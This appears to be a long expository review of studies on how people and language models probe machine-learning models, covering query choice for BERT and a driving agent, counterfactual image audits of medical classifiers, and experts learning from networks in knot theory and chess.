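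The group with the word list lowered BERT's confidence by about 14 points more than the control group and flipped more than twice as many of its answers, even though the list was no longer on the screen. But the group was no better at predicting BERT's answers. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations without understanding how the model combines them. A participant who knows that "my" and "family" count towards "fake" can lower the model's confidence by removing those words. To predict the answer, she would have to weigh them against every other word in the review.

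A word list also carries over from one review to the next, while local highlights describe only one review. Integrated gradients helped people while the highlights were visible, but the benefit disappeared in the tests. LIME didn't help at either stage. Without the list, the linear copy's weights gave a gain of 5 points over the control group, which could have been chance. The linear model's own weights gave a gain of 2.9 points, which Arora and colleagues call significant, but it could also have been chance because the 95% interval in their table runs from −0.2 to 6.0.

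The explanations changed which queries people chose. In the LIME group, 67% of first word replacements were on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with the 20% expected if people had ignored the highlights. But LIME's highlights weren't very useful, since edits to those words lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear copy.

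### Asking for clips of a driving agent

Some models, such as reinforcement-learning agents, make a long series of decisions, each of which affects the next. These agents are programs that have learned through rewards how to act in an environment, such as how to drive a simulated car. Users learn little about how an agent behaves over time by changing one input and looking at one output. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a system that lets users describe a situation and watch clips of the agent in it. They also compared people who chose their own clips with people who watched a preselected set. The hotel study had no such comparison group.

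In pilot studies, the researchers let people describe in their own words the behaviour they wanted to see from an agent that plays the video game Frogger. The requests were often too vague for a computer to match, such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log." The final version uses drop-down menus instead. For the highway agent, which drives a green car on a four-lane road, the user chooses the car's lane and its position relative to other cars at the start and end of the clip, and can add a condition on what happens in between. These options allow 30,000 different queries.

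To find matching clips, ASQ-IT first needs a description of each frame in a library of recorded drives. An expert defines simple properties, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car", and the software works out which of them hold in each frame. It then turns the user's choices into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for how properties change over time. Suppose the user wants clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and stays behind a car until it reaches lane 4. The formula is

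(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane-4),

where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame" and U means "until". The software reads a recording forwards until it reaches a frame where a matching clip could end, then reads backwards from there to find where the clip starts. It repeats this through the rest of the recording and shows the user up to four matches at a time, chosen at random. All the clips come from drives that have already happened. If the agent never got into a situation, or never managed a manoeuvre, the user can't see it try.

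Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in artificial intelligence or machine learning used the clips to look for a fault. Eight used ASQ-IT. The other five watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks out important and varied moments, and could go through 40 of them in order. The researchers had combined two driving programs so that the car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on tried to crash into other cars. Participants watched two clips of the faulty car, suggested what might trigger the change, and used their system to check.

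A participant scored 3 for naming the exact trigger, 2 for including it among several suggestions, 1 for a partly right answer and 0 for an unrelated one. The final answer had to be a single trigger, so nobody could score 2 at that stage.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | Preselected clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among first suggestions | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
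| Average score, first suggestions | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score, final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Hypotheses rejected per person | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| New hypotheses while checking, whole group | 9 | 1 |
| Clips watched per person while checking | 30 | 47 |

Both groups rejected about the same number of hypotheses, but three of the four people who had found the right trigger before watching the preselected clips later rejected it for something more general. They couldn't ask for the clips that would have settled the question. One of them reported needing to refute something but repeatedly seeing the same behaviour, and said that even a hundred more videos wouldn't help. In the ASQ-IT group, four people's scores rose and nobody's fell. One person first thought the car was speeding up to catch others, and reached the right answer after nine queries and 72 clips.

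Another ASQ-IT user thought the trigger was either "in lane 2 and above another car" or just "above another car". A search for clips with the car above another returned mostly clips in lane 2, where both hypotheses predict a fault. To separate the hypotheses, the participant then asked for clips that started in lane 3 and ended in lane 4. The participant also tested and rejected the idea that lane 2 alone was the trigger, and reached the correct answer.

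People who chose their own queries sometimes still made mistakes. One ASQ-IT user settled on a partly correct trigger and became more confident in it while checking, which Amitai and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. Another found the exact trigger but gave a different final answer.

These results are only suggestive, because one group had eight people and the other had five. The group with preselected clips also started with much better suggestions, so it had more room to get worse. The scoring caused some of its decline too, since three of its five members began with a score of 2 and had to end with either 1 or 3.

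### Language models as questioners

Amitai and colleagues suggest that a language model could turn a user's words into queries. A language model can also propose the queries itself, in which case its habits in choosing questions matter as much as a person's. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Wason's task to eight language models, all from 2025 or earlier. They ran three of the models both with and without a stage of written reasoning before each answer, which made eleven set-ups in total.

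Each game began with three numbers that fitted four rules, one of which was the hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the language model stated its current guess, proposed three new numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule. The researchers counted a game as solved if any of the guesses was right. They also counted how many of the proposed sets fitted the model's current guess and how many broke it. They ran 80 games for each set-up.

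Between 58% and 88% of the queries from each of the eleven models were positive tests, meaning sets that fitted the model's current guess. The share of games solved ranged from 6% for the smallest model without written reasoning to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick a feature of the example, imagine three numbers that are opposite in that respect, and test them. "Dual goal" is the DAX and MED version of the task, in which the model has to find both rules.

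| Average share of games solved | No extra instruction | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups with written reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Both instructions led to statistically significant increases in negative tests and solved games in the six set-ups with written reasoning. Results were mixed in the five set-ups without it, and "dual goal" made three of them worse. The paper's headline rise from 42% to 56% matches only the set-ups with written reasoning.

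Set-ups that tried more negative tests tended to solve more games, but choosing such tests is only part of the skill. Three models were run both with and without written reasoning, and with it they solved more games while trying proportionally fewer negative tests. The largest of them solved 41% of games with written reasoning, up from 33%, while its ratio of negative to positive tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The ratio is also a weak measure because, as Klayman and Ha pointed out, positive tests can expose a guess that is too broad. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their hidden rules were generally broad. Some were narrow, however, such as "all cube numbers".

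Training can also instill the habit. The researchers fine-tuned two of the models on queries those models had proposed under the "think in opposites" instruction. Afterwards the models solved about as many games without the instruction as they had with it. They also improved on a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, though by less than when given the instruction directly.

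## Specialists comparing altered images

A questioner can choose which field of a loan application or which word of a hotel review to change. A photograph of a mole has only pixels, and changing a few of them means nothing to a dermatologist, who thinks in terms of borders, colours and pigment patterns. One solution is to have software create a counterfactual input by altering the picture until the model's output changes, then ask a specialist to name the features that differ.

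The fullest example of this method is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), an audit of five skin-cancer classifiers.

### Five classifiers and two sets of photographs

Each classifier takes a picture of a skin lesion and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the lesion is to be malignant. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection come from phone apps. DeepDerm reproduces an academic classifier praised for performing as well as dermatologists. ModelDerm is also academic, and a later version of it is approved for use in Europe. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is a smaller imitation of the program that won a 2020 competition.

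The researchers used two sets of photographs. One had 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. The other had 889 clinical images from ordinary cameras. Both sets contained only melanomas, a form of skin cancer, and harmless lesions that resemble them. None of the classifiers performed satisfactorily on a third set of 282 images, the only set known to contain none of the images they were trained on.

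DeGrave and colleagues first tried heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. They used three methods and learned little more than that the lesion seemed to matter. A heat map can't separate a lesion's colour from its pigment pattern, because both are in the same place.

### How software makes the two versions

The researchers trained ten generators, one for each pairing of a classifier with an image set. Each generator is a neural network that takes a photograph and a target score and returns an altered photograph. The training had three goals.

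1. The altered photograph should look real. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
2. The classifier should give the altered photograph roughly the target score.
3. The photograph should stay close to the original. If the generator receives its own altered image and the original score, it should return something like the original photograph.

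Training minimises a weighted sum of the failures on these goals, with weights of 1, 1 and 3. An earlier version of the method gave the third goal a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered that weight until they could see the changes, so the size of the changes depends on their choice of weight as well as on the classifier.

A generator could also change features that don't affect the classifier's score. In the earlier version of the method, the discriminator compared each altered image with real images that had received a similar score. If melanoma photographs often include a ruler, a generator trained this way might add rulers to its malignant versions even if rulers have no effect on the score. DeGrave and colleagues removed this pressure to add rulers by having the discriminator compare altered images with real images of every score.

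To test the change, they put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma photograph used to train two generators, one of each design, but trained the classifier on photographs without dots. The generator with the old design altered the dot, while the one with the new design did not. This is good evidence for the new design, but the test covered only one artificial feature, so the dermatologists could still have seen some differences that didn't affect the classifiers.

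Training the generators required white-box access, because it involves tracing how small changes to an image affect the classifier's output, but the dermatologists saw only the images. The researchers extracted the two phone classifiers from the apps' installation files. Developers of other well-known classifiers declined to share their models, so the audit did not include those models.

### Two dermatologists describe the differences

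The generator made a benign and a malignant version of each original photograph. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other, not with the original. If a generator blurs everything slightly, the blur appears in both versions, so nobody will mistake it for something the classifier uses.

The researchers kept a pair only if the classifier rated one version benign and the other malignant. They also discarded images in which either dermatologist saw artefacts, such as marks resembling water droplets. An original stayed in the study only if its versions passed for all five classifiers. The final sample had 92 clinical and 100 dermoscopic originals, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

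Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, then examined the pairs independently. For each pair, they said which image looked more like a melanoma, listed the attributes that differed, and said which image had more of each. The software put the malignant version on the left or right at random and mixed the pairs from different classifiers. This blinding mattered because both dermatologists were co-authors and could have had expectations about the results. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so 960 would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

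The dermatologists described the first 100 image pairs in their own words. The researchers then worked with them to group similar phrases, so that "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became a single attribute, the prominence of skin grooves. After that, the dermatologists could choose from the list or type something new.

Each attribute has a score for each direction, which is the share of all judgements that recorded it in that direction. If two dermatologists each judge 100 pairs, they make 200 judgements. If 50 of those record more hair in the benign version and 20 record more in the malignant version, the scores are 25% and 10%. The researchers assigned an attribute a main direction if one score was more than twice the other, so hair would count as a benign sign. If the counts were 50 and 30, hair would have no main direction.

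### What the classifiers relied on

The dermatologists recorded darker pigmentation of the lesion in most pairs, and it was the most common difference for every classifier on both image sets. The table gives the main results.

| Attribute | Version that usually had more of it | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Dark pigment in the lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | All five classifiers |
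| Number of colours in the lesion | Malignant | Both image sets |
| Irregular pigment network | Malignant | DeepDerm and both phone apps, dermoscopic images |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Malignant | Mainly SIIM-ISIC |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant on clinical ones | Both image sets |
| Grooves in the surrounding skin | Benign | Scanoma and ModelDerm |
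| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | Several classifiers |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | Mainly dermoscopic images |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant | Clinical images, especially with SIIM-ISIC |

Dermatologists use the first four attributes, but DeGrave and colleagues found no medical literature showing that dermatologists commonly use the others. Some of these might still be informative. Brown spots can indicate years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair can suggest where on the body the lesion is. But colour balance depends on the lighting and the camera, and the researchers think it is almost certainly a shortcut feature.

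The findings also help explain individual mistakes. Scanoma called one harmless lesion malignant partly because its pigment was dark and irregular, and the study's dermatologists said they would have ordered a biopsy. It made the same mistake with another harmless lesion partly because the surrounding skin lacked grooves, an error dermatologists would have had no reason to expect.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

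By asking which image looked more like a melanoma, the researchers could check whether the dermatologists and the classifiers agreed. Two people guessing between two images would agree about half the time, so the raw rate of agreement is misleading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each party gives each answer. The formula has the same form as the normalised gain of Mayne and colleagues. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

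Suppose a dermatologist judges 100 pairs, with the malignant version on the left in half of them, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5. If she picks the malignant version 80 times, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. If she picks it only 35 times, kappa is −0.3. She must then be responding to some of the same features as the classifier but interpreting them the opposite way, because otherwise she would pick the malignant version about 50 times.

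The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers, but for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, agreement was lower than expected by chance (kappa was negative). ModelDerm had been trained only on clinical images, and on dermoscopic ones it rated darker lesions as more likely to be benign. In one case it missed a melanoma, and the comparison suggested that it would have classified the lesion correctly had the lesion been lighter and redder, with less hair around it.

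The dermatologists agreed most with Scanoma on both image sets, although other classifiers were better at identifying melanomas. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is good, because it can use features that experts recognise and still weigh them badly.

### Checking one attribute by changing it

A generated pair usually differs in several ways. The malignant version may have a darker lesion, pinker skin and less hair, so a dermatologist can't tell from one pair how much each change contributed to the model's output. Researchers can check this directly with a single-attribute intervention, in which they change only one attribute of a real photograph and see whether the output changes as predicted.

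DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of colour. They converted all 20,260 dermoscopic photographs into a format that stores lightness separately from colour, shifted the colour by a fixed amount in various directions, and ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm gave pinker photographs lower malignancy scores, while Scanoma gave them higher ones, as expected from the dermatologists' descriptions. The effects on the other classifiers also fit the descriptions.

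The shift changed the colour of the lesion as well as the skin around it, so the result supports the researchers' view that "pinker skin" meant a change in the colour balance of the whole picture. It doesn't show that the surrounding skin has a separate effect.

DeGrave and colleagues couldn't check most of the other attributes this way. Software can shift an image's colour with simple arithmetic, but no existing method could reliably add an irregular pigment network without altering something else. A generator can add one, but the check is meant to be independent of the generator. Colour was the only attribute they tested, so they go too far in taking the experiment as validation of the attributes they identified. Its success makes the method more credible, but the evidence for hair, brown spots and skin grooves is still only the generated pairs and the dermatologists' descriptions.

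### What the counts can't show

The colour experiment also shows that the frequency of an attribute doesn't measure its effect. The dermatologists recorded a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs. But when the researchers shifted the colour, DeepDerm's output changed the most, with its score falling by 0.17. Frequency also depends on how many photographs an attribute is relevant to, what the generator tends to change, and how easily a dermatologist notices the change, so a faint change with a large effect could have a low count.

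The darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions could represent a darker skin tone, worse lighting or a different camera setting, and the generator can't separate these causes. If the cause is skin tone, the classifiers may be more likely to call lesions malignant on people with darker skin. Lighting could also produce a bias, less directly, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately than light skin. The darkening was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which had trained only on light skin. The audit gives a good reason to test for bias, but it can't identify the mechanism.

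The dermatologists could record only what they could see and describe, and a classifier may respond to patterns that people don't notice. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, describe a related problem with pictures of the retina, where the smallest change that reverses an ordinary classifier's decision can be almost invisible. To get visible signs of disease, they guided their image generator with both the ordinary classifier and a second one trained to resist tiny changes. The resulting pictures are easier to interpret, but they no longer depend only on the ordinary classifier. The experts in that study judged whether the pictures looked real and showed meaningful signs of disease, which tests the generator, but they didn't try to work out how the classifier decides.

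The dermatology audit also lacks a simulation test, so we don't know how faithful its account is. Predictions would be difficult anyway, because the account lists which attributes raise or lower a model's score but not by how much. For a dark lesion on hairy skin, the two attributes push Scanoma's score in opposite directions, according to the account, but it doesn't show which has the larger effect.

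### Pathologists with a checklist

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, applied the same idea to microscope slides of cancer. Their system, MoPaDi, cuts each slide into small square tiles and converts each tile into a list of 512 numbers, z. A classifier works from these numbers. To make a counterfactual, MoPaDi shifts them towards another class:

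ẑ = z + α · k · d,

where d is the direction that raises the classifier's score for the new class, k is a constant and α sets the size of the step. A diffusion model, which builds images by removing noise in stages, turns the new numbers back into a tile. By increasing α gradually, the researchers produce a series of pictures in which the tissue slowly changes.

The researchers in this study trained new classifiers on MoPaDi's own numbers. The dermatology audit examined classifiers that mostly came from other developers, which is harder.

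For three tasks, pathologists filled in a checklist of tissue features. They saw a row of four or five pictures, from the original tile on the left to the counterfactual on the right, and ticked the features present in the first and the last. Three pathologists worked on two of the tasks, and a trainee joined them for the third, which compared healthy bowel lining with tumour. When a tumour tile changed towards healthy tissue, abnormal nuclei and disorganised growth disappeared, and cells resembling the mucus-producing cells of healthy bowel appeared. When a healthy tile changed towards tumour, the reverse happened.

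In another task, the classifier looked for microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA that affects some bowel cancers. Pathologists examined 52 series of pictures. As the classifier's score for instability rose, the tissue lost its orderly glands, gained mucus and grew in more solid sheets, all known signs of instability. However, the classifier was only moderately accurate. Given one patient with high instability and one without, it would score the first higher about 73% of the time. Žigutytė and colleagues therefore treat the pictures as a way to check what the classifier learned and as a source of hypotheses about the disease.

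Features that stay the same can also be informative. In the task that compared two types of lung cancer, some tiles kept clear signs of the original type even though the classifier had changed its answer. A pathologist would therefore be wrong to assume that the classifier used all the textbook signs. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that it may give priority to other features.

The checklist results need some caution because the researchers report the share of pictures in which at least one pathologist ticked a feature. If three pathologists each tick a feature wrongly in 10% of pictures, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will do so in 27%. The researchers also calculated kappa for each feature, which helps because it corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two pathologists each tick a rare feature in 5 of 100 pictures, but never in the same ones. They agree on 90 pictures,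 but the number expected by chance is 90.5, so kappa is about −0.05.

Another weakness is that the original picture was always on the left, so a pathologist who recognised it as tumour could guess that the tissue would become healthier and look for signs of that. The dermatologists didn't have this clue because the order of each pair was random.

### Separating stain from tissue

Laboratories stain tissue to make it visible, and the colours vary between laboratories. Many of the MoPaDi pictures changed in colour as well as in tissue structure, so the classifier might have been relying on the stain. To measure the stain's effect, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids from each pair of original and counterfactual images. One had the original tissue with the counterfactual's stain, and the other had the counterfactual's tissue with the original stain.

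Suppose the classifier's raw score for instability is −4 for the original image, −3 when only the stain changes, 3 when only the tissue changes, and 5 when both change. Changing the stain adds 1 point if it is done first and 2 if it is done second, so its average contribution is 1.5. Changing the tissue adds 7 or 8 points, an average of 7.5. The two averages add up to the full change of 9.

In the real data from 108 patients, moving towards instability raised the score by a median of 8.9 points. The median contribution was 7.4 for tissue and 1.1 for stain, and tissue contributed more than stain in every patient. The method for swapping stains isn't perfect, so these numbers are approximate. The tissue figure also combines every tissue feature, so the classifier's reliance on glands or mucus in particular remains as unproven as the dermatology classifiers' reliance on hair.

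The researchers also gave the pictures to three other classifiers, whose scores moved in the same direction. This is evidence that the pictures contain signs of instability that other classifiers detect. It is weaker evidence of how the original classifier decides, particularly since all four were trained on the same group of patients.

### Laypeople and chest X-rays

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested in *GANterfactual* whether counterfactual images help people predict a classifier's output, which neither the dermatology audit nor the pathology study did. They recruited 122 people online and asked them to predict the output of a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They excluded four who never looked at the explanations or didn't engage seriously with the study. The participants weren't specialists, and only eight of the remaining 118 reported any experience in health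 care.

One group saw counterfactual X-rays, another saw heat maps made by LIME, and the third saw heat maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces an output back through a neural network. Participants used a slider to fade from the original X-ray to the explanation. They first gave their own diagnosis, then predicted the classifier's, and then learned its actual answer. The researchers used 12 X-rays and, like Hase and Bansal, included equal numbers that the classifier had got right and wrong.

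The group with counterfactuals made much better predictions, by 1.47 standard deviations compared with the LRP group and 1.55 compared with the LIME group. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, a difference of 1.5 means that the average person with counterfactuals did better than about 93% of those with heat maps.

This result probably overstates how much participants learned about the classifier. They could see the explanation while making each prediction, and the generator was designed to produce an X-ray of the opposite class. If the lungs became clearer as the slider moved, the classifier had probably classified the original as pneumonia. Anyone who noticed this could get most answers right without working out how the classifier reached its decision. Hase and Bansal kept explained cases apart from test cases to prevent this problem. The study also had no group without explanations,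 so the heat maps may have improved people's predictions, made no difference or made them worse.

The participants also described what the classifier based its decisions on, a task in which the explanations revealed the answer less directly. The counterfactual group again did better, by 0.85 standard deviations over the LRP group and 0.66 over the LIME group. Many of its members correctly mentioned cloudiness in the lungs, while people with heat maps often named places, such as the spine, the abdomen or the armpits. Cloudiness is a texture that can appear across the lungs, so a map of important areas shows it poorly.

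Even this result assumes that the classifier relied on cloudiness. Mertes and colleagues marked cloudiness as the right answer because the pneumonia images in the training data were those labelled as showing it, but they didn't check the assumption separately. If the classifier had also learned a shortcut from the area around the lungs, some of the answers they marked wrong would have been partly right.

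Mertes and colleagues also deliberately exaggerated the image changes so that laypeople could see them. They trained the generator to produce images for which the classifier gave the opposite answer with high confidence. They warn that specialists might prefer smaller changes, closer to the point where the classifier's answer switches.

### Free description or a checklist

The dermatology audit shows the main advantage of letting specialists describe the differences in their own words. Skin grooves, hair and colour balance aren't standard signs of melanoma, so a checklist based on medical guidelines would probably have left them out. The dermatologists would then have reported mostly sensible features, and the classifiers would have looked more trustworthy than they were.

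The MoPaDi checklists had this weakness. They listed tissue features relevant to each diagnosis, so the researchers had to investigate staining separately after noticing colour changes. For breast and liver cancer, two reviewers instead summarised the changes in 16 examples per classifier. In one direction of the breast cancer task, both reviewers noted darker nuclei in five of eight examples. These summaries could reveal unexpected features, but eight examples are too few to estimate frequencies reliably.

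Answers are harder to count when experts describe the changes in their own words. Someone has to decide which phrases mean the same thing, and if a dermatologist doesn't mention hair, it may not have changed, or she may not have looked at it. A checklist makes answers easier to compare because it reminds every expert to consider the same features. An expert may still leave a box empty because she overlooked the feature, but this is less likely when the feature is listed on the screen.

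DeGrave and colleagues combined the two by building their list from the dermatologists' own words. This kept the unusual attributes and made the later pairs quicker to describe. But a list can affect what people notice. Once "skin grooves" was an option, the dermatologists may have looked for grooves more often. The final counts combine judgements from before and after the list existed. None of these studies gave experts the same images with and without a list, so nobody knows how large this effect is.

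In a 2024 study by Lang and colleagues at Google, a system called StylEx picked out the visual attributes most relevant to a classifier and displayed them so that experts could suggest explanations. The review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* describes its use on chest X-rays and on photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye. StylEx could expose patterns that experts would otherwise miss, because it isolates attributes before anyone names them, whereas the dermatologists had to find the differences in each pair themselves. Experts still have to interpret the attributes, and the review notes that social factors and biases in the data can complicate this and that the method can't establish causes. For example, a classifier might predict a patient's sex from traces of make-up in a photograph of the eye, and an expert who considers only anatomy might miss this.

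## Experts drawing new knowledge from a model

The dermatologists in the skin-cancer audit wanted to know how the classifiers decided. Other experts study a model to learn about its subject, such as knots, chess or the human eye. If a network predicts something that experts can't, it must be using a pattern they have missed, and studying the network may help them find it.

An expert who does this can discover something true about the world while misunderstanding the model. Suppose the questioner in the loan example misreads some outputs and concludes that the model favours applicants with a guarantor. She then finds in the bank's repayment records that people with guarantors do repay more often, but the model doesn't use the guarantor field. An expert can also describe a model correctly and draw a false conclusion about the world. For example, she may be right that a model approves people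 because they applied online, but wrong to think that online applicants are more reliable.

The repayment records can confirm what the questioner discovered about borrowers, but they aren't evidence of how the model decides. To check her account of the model, she has to change the guarantor field and see whether the output changes, or use the account to predict outputs on new cases.

### A theorem about knots

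In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two knots are equivalent if someone could turn one into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians study knots through invariants, quantities that equivalent knots share. The signature, for example, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Other invariants come from geometry, because the space around most knots has a natural hyperbolic (negatively curved) geometry that gives it definite lengths, angles and volume.

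Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that the geometric and algebraic invariants of knots were related, but didn't know how. They trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic invariant, from its geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of new knots, against a baseline of 25%, so the signature was related to the geometric invariants.

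They then calculated an attribution for each invariant. If L is the network's error on a knot and x is the value of the invariant, the attribution is the average of |∂L/∂x| over all the knots, which measures how much the error changes when x changes slightly. Three invariants had clearly higher attributions than the rest, and a new network that received only those three was as accurate as the original.

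All three describe the surface of a tube around the knot. This surface is geometrically flat, so it can unroll into a parallelogram. One side, the longitude, runs once along the knot and has length λ. The other side, the meridian, runs once around the tube. If the longitude lies along the horizontal axis, a complex number μ describes the meridian, with a real part for its horizontal extent and an imaginary part for its height. The three numbers are λ and the two parts of μ. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

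slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|²,

where K is the knot and Re means the real part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from a rectangle. If the meridian is at right angles to the longitude, Re(μ) is 0 and so is the slope.

For the stevedore knot, λ is 3.928 and μ is 0.724 + 1.016i, so the slope is about 1.83. The knot's signature is 0. Another knot has a slope of −18.6 and a signature of −8. In both cases, the slope is within 3 of twice the signature. A linear model using only the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy.

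The mathematicians first conjectured that the knot's volume limits the gap between the two quantities:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ · vol(K) + c₂,

where σ is the signature, vol is the hyperbolic volume of the space around the knot, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large datasets supported this. The team then built about 36,000 knots of an unusual kind in order to break the conjecture, and found counterexamples.

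Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, show how the conjecture fails. When three strands of a knot that run in the same direction are twisted together, each full twist lowers the slope by about 9 and the signature by about 4. Twice the signature therefore falls by about 8, so the gap between it and the slope grows by about 1. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists there are, so the gap eventually exceeds any bound that depends only on volume.

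The theorem they proved is

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³,

where c is a constant and inj is the injectivity radius. This is roughly the radius of the largest ball that fits into the narrowest part of the space outside the tube without overlapping itself. Repeated twisting makes this space very narrow, so the bound loosens for the knots that broke the conjecture. For most knots the injectivity radius isn't particularly small, and the calculations suggest that c could be as low as 0.3.

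The proof covers every hyperbolic knot, so the discovery no longer depends on the network. The evidence about how the network decides is weaker. The attributions measure its sensitivity to each input, but they don't show that it calculates the slope. Davies and colleagues infer that the slope captures everything the network learned about the signature, because predicting from the slope alone is just as accurate. But two models that are each right on 78% of knots can give different answers on up to 44% of them. A better check would be whether the slope predicts the network's outputs, including its mistakes.

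Researchers also dispute how much the network contributed. Google DeepMind (2021) credited attribution with guiding one of the mathematicians, Marc Lackenby, to the slope. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, divides the work into eleven steps and finds that only two used machine learning. Machine learning identified three useful invariants out of about twelve, but the mathematicians worked out the formula, found the counterexamples and proved the theorem. Davis argues that with so few inputs, such a simple relation and millions of examples, conventional statistics would probably have been enough. He didn't run that analysis, and a linear regression might have missed part of the relation because the slope isn't a linear combination of the three invariants. But other standard methods can handle that, so his criticism is reasonable.

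Davis accepts that the network mattered more to the paper's other result, on how to calculate certain polynomials from graphs. Some of these graphs have more than 360,000 nodes, so their structure is hard to grasp. Attribution showed that one type of edge was unusually common in the parts of the graph that most affected the network's predictions. The mathematicians hadn't expected this, and it led them to a way of splitting each graph into two parts, which they used to prove a formula for the polynomial.

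### Teaching grandmasters new chess ideas

Chess players usually can't prove that an idea is good the way mathematicians can prove a conjecture. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn new ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than they do. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while a search explores possible continuations.

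The researchers looked for concepts in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. For a given position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with others that its search had rated lower. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the preferred and lower-rated continuations. The weighted sum measures how strongly the concept is present, so the preferred continuation always has at least as much of it. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality runs the other way.

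To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. They then filtered the concepts in two ways.

1. A concept had to be teachable. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
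2. A concept had to be new. The researchers tried to reconstruct v from patterns in the network's activations on AlphaZero's games, and then from its activations on human games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Fewer than 2% of the concepts passed both stages. The researchers then taught 13 concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts. For each concept, they first solved about four puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

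| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, which would be right if the fourth grandmaster had also solved 7 of 16. The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%.

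Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern and average would give at least 0.32. Even so, the gain could be as much as 2.7 standard errors above zero, so there is some evidence of a real improvement.

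It's less clear what caused the improvement. The later puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided them at random. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for surprising moves in general, though Schut and colleagues consider this less likely because grandmasters look for such moves all the time. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's continuations from random positions and then solved the same final puzzles. The researchers made this comparison when they taught the early version of AlphaZero, which learned more from the concept positions than from random ones. They didn't repeat it with people, and with only four grandmasters a control group would have been tiny.

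The grandmasters' comments give some support to the idea that they learned something new about chess. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". The grandmaster's score on the concept behind this puzzle rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

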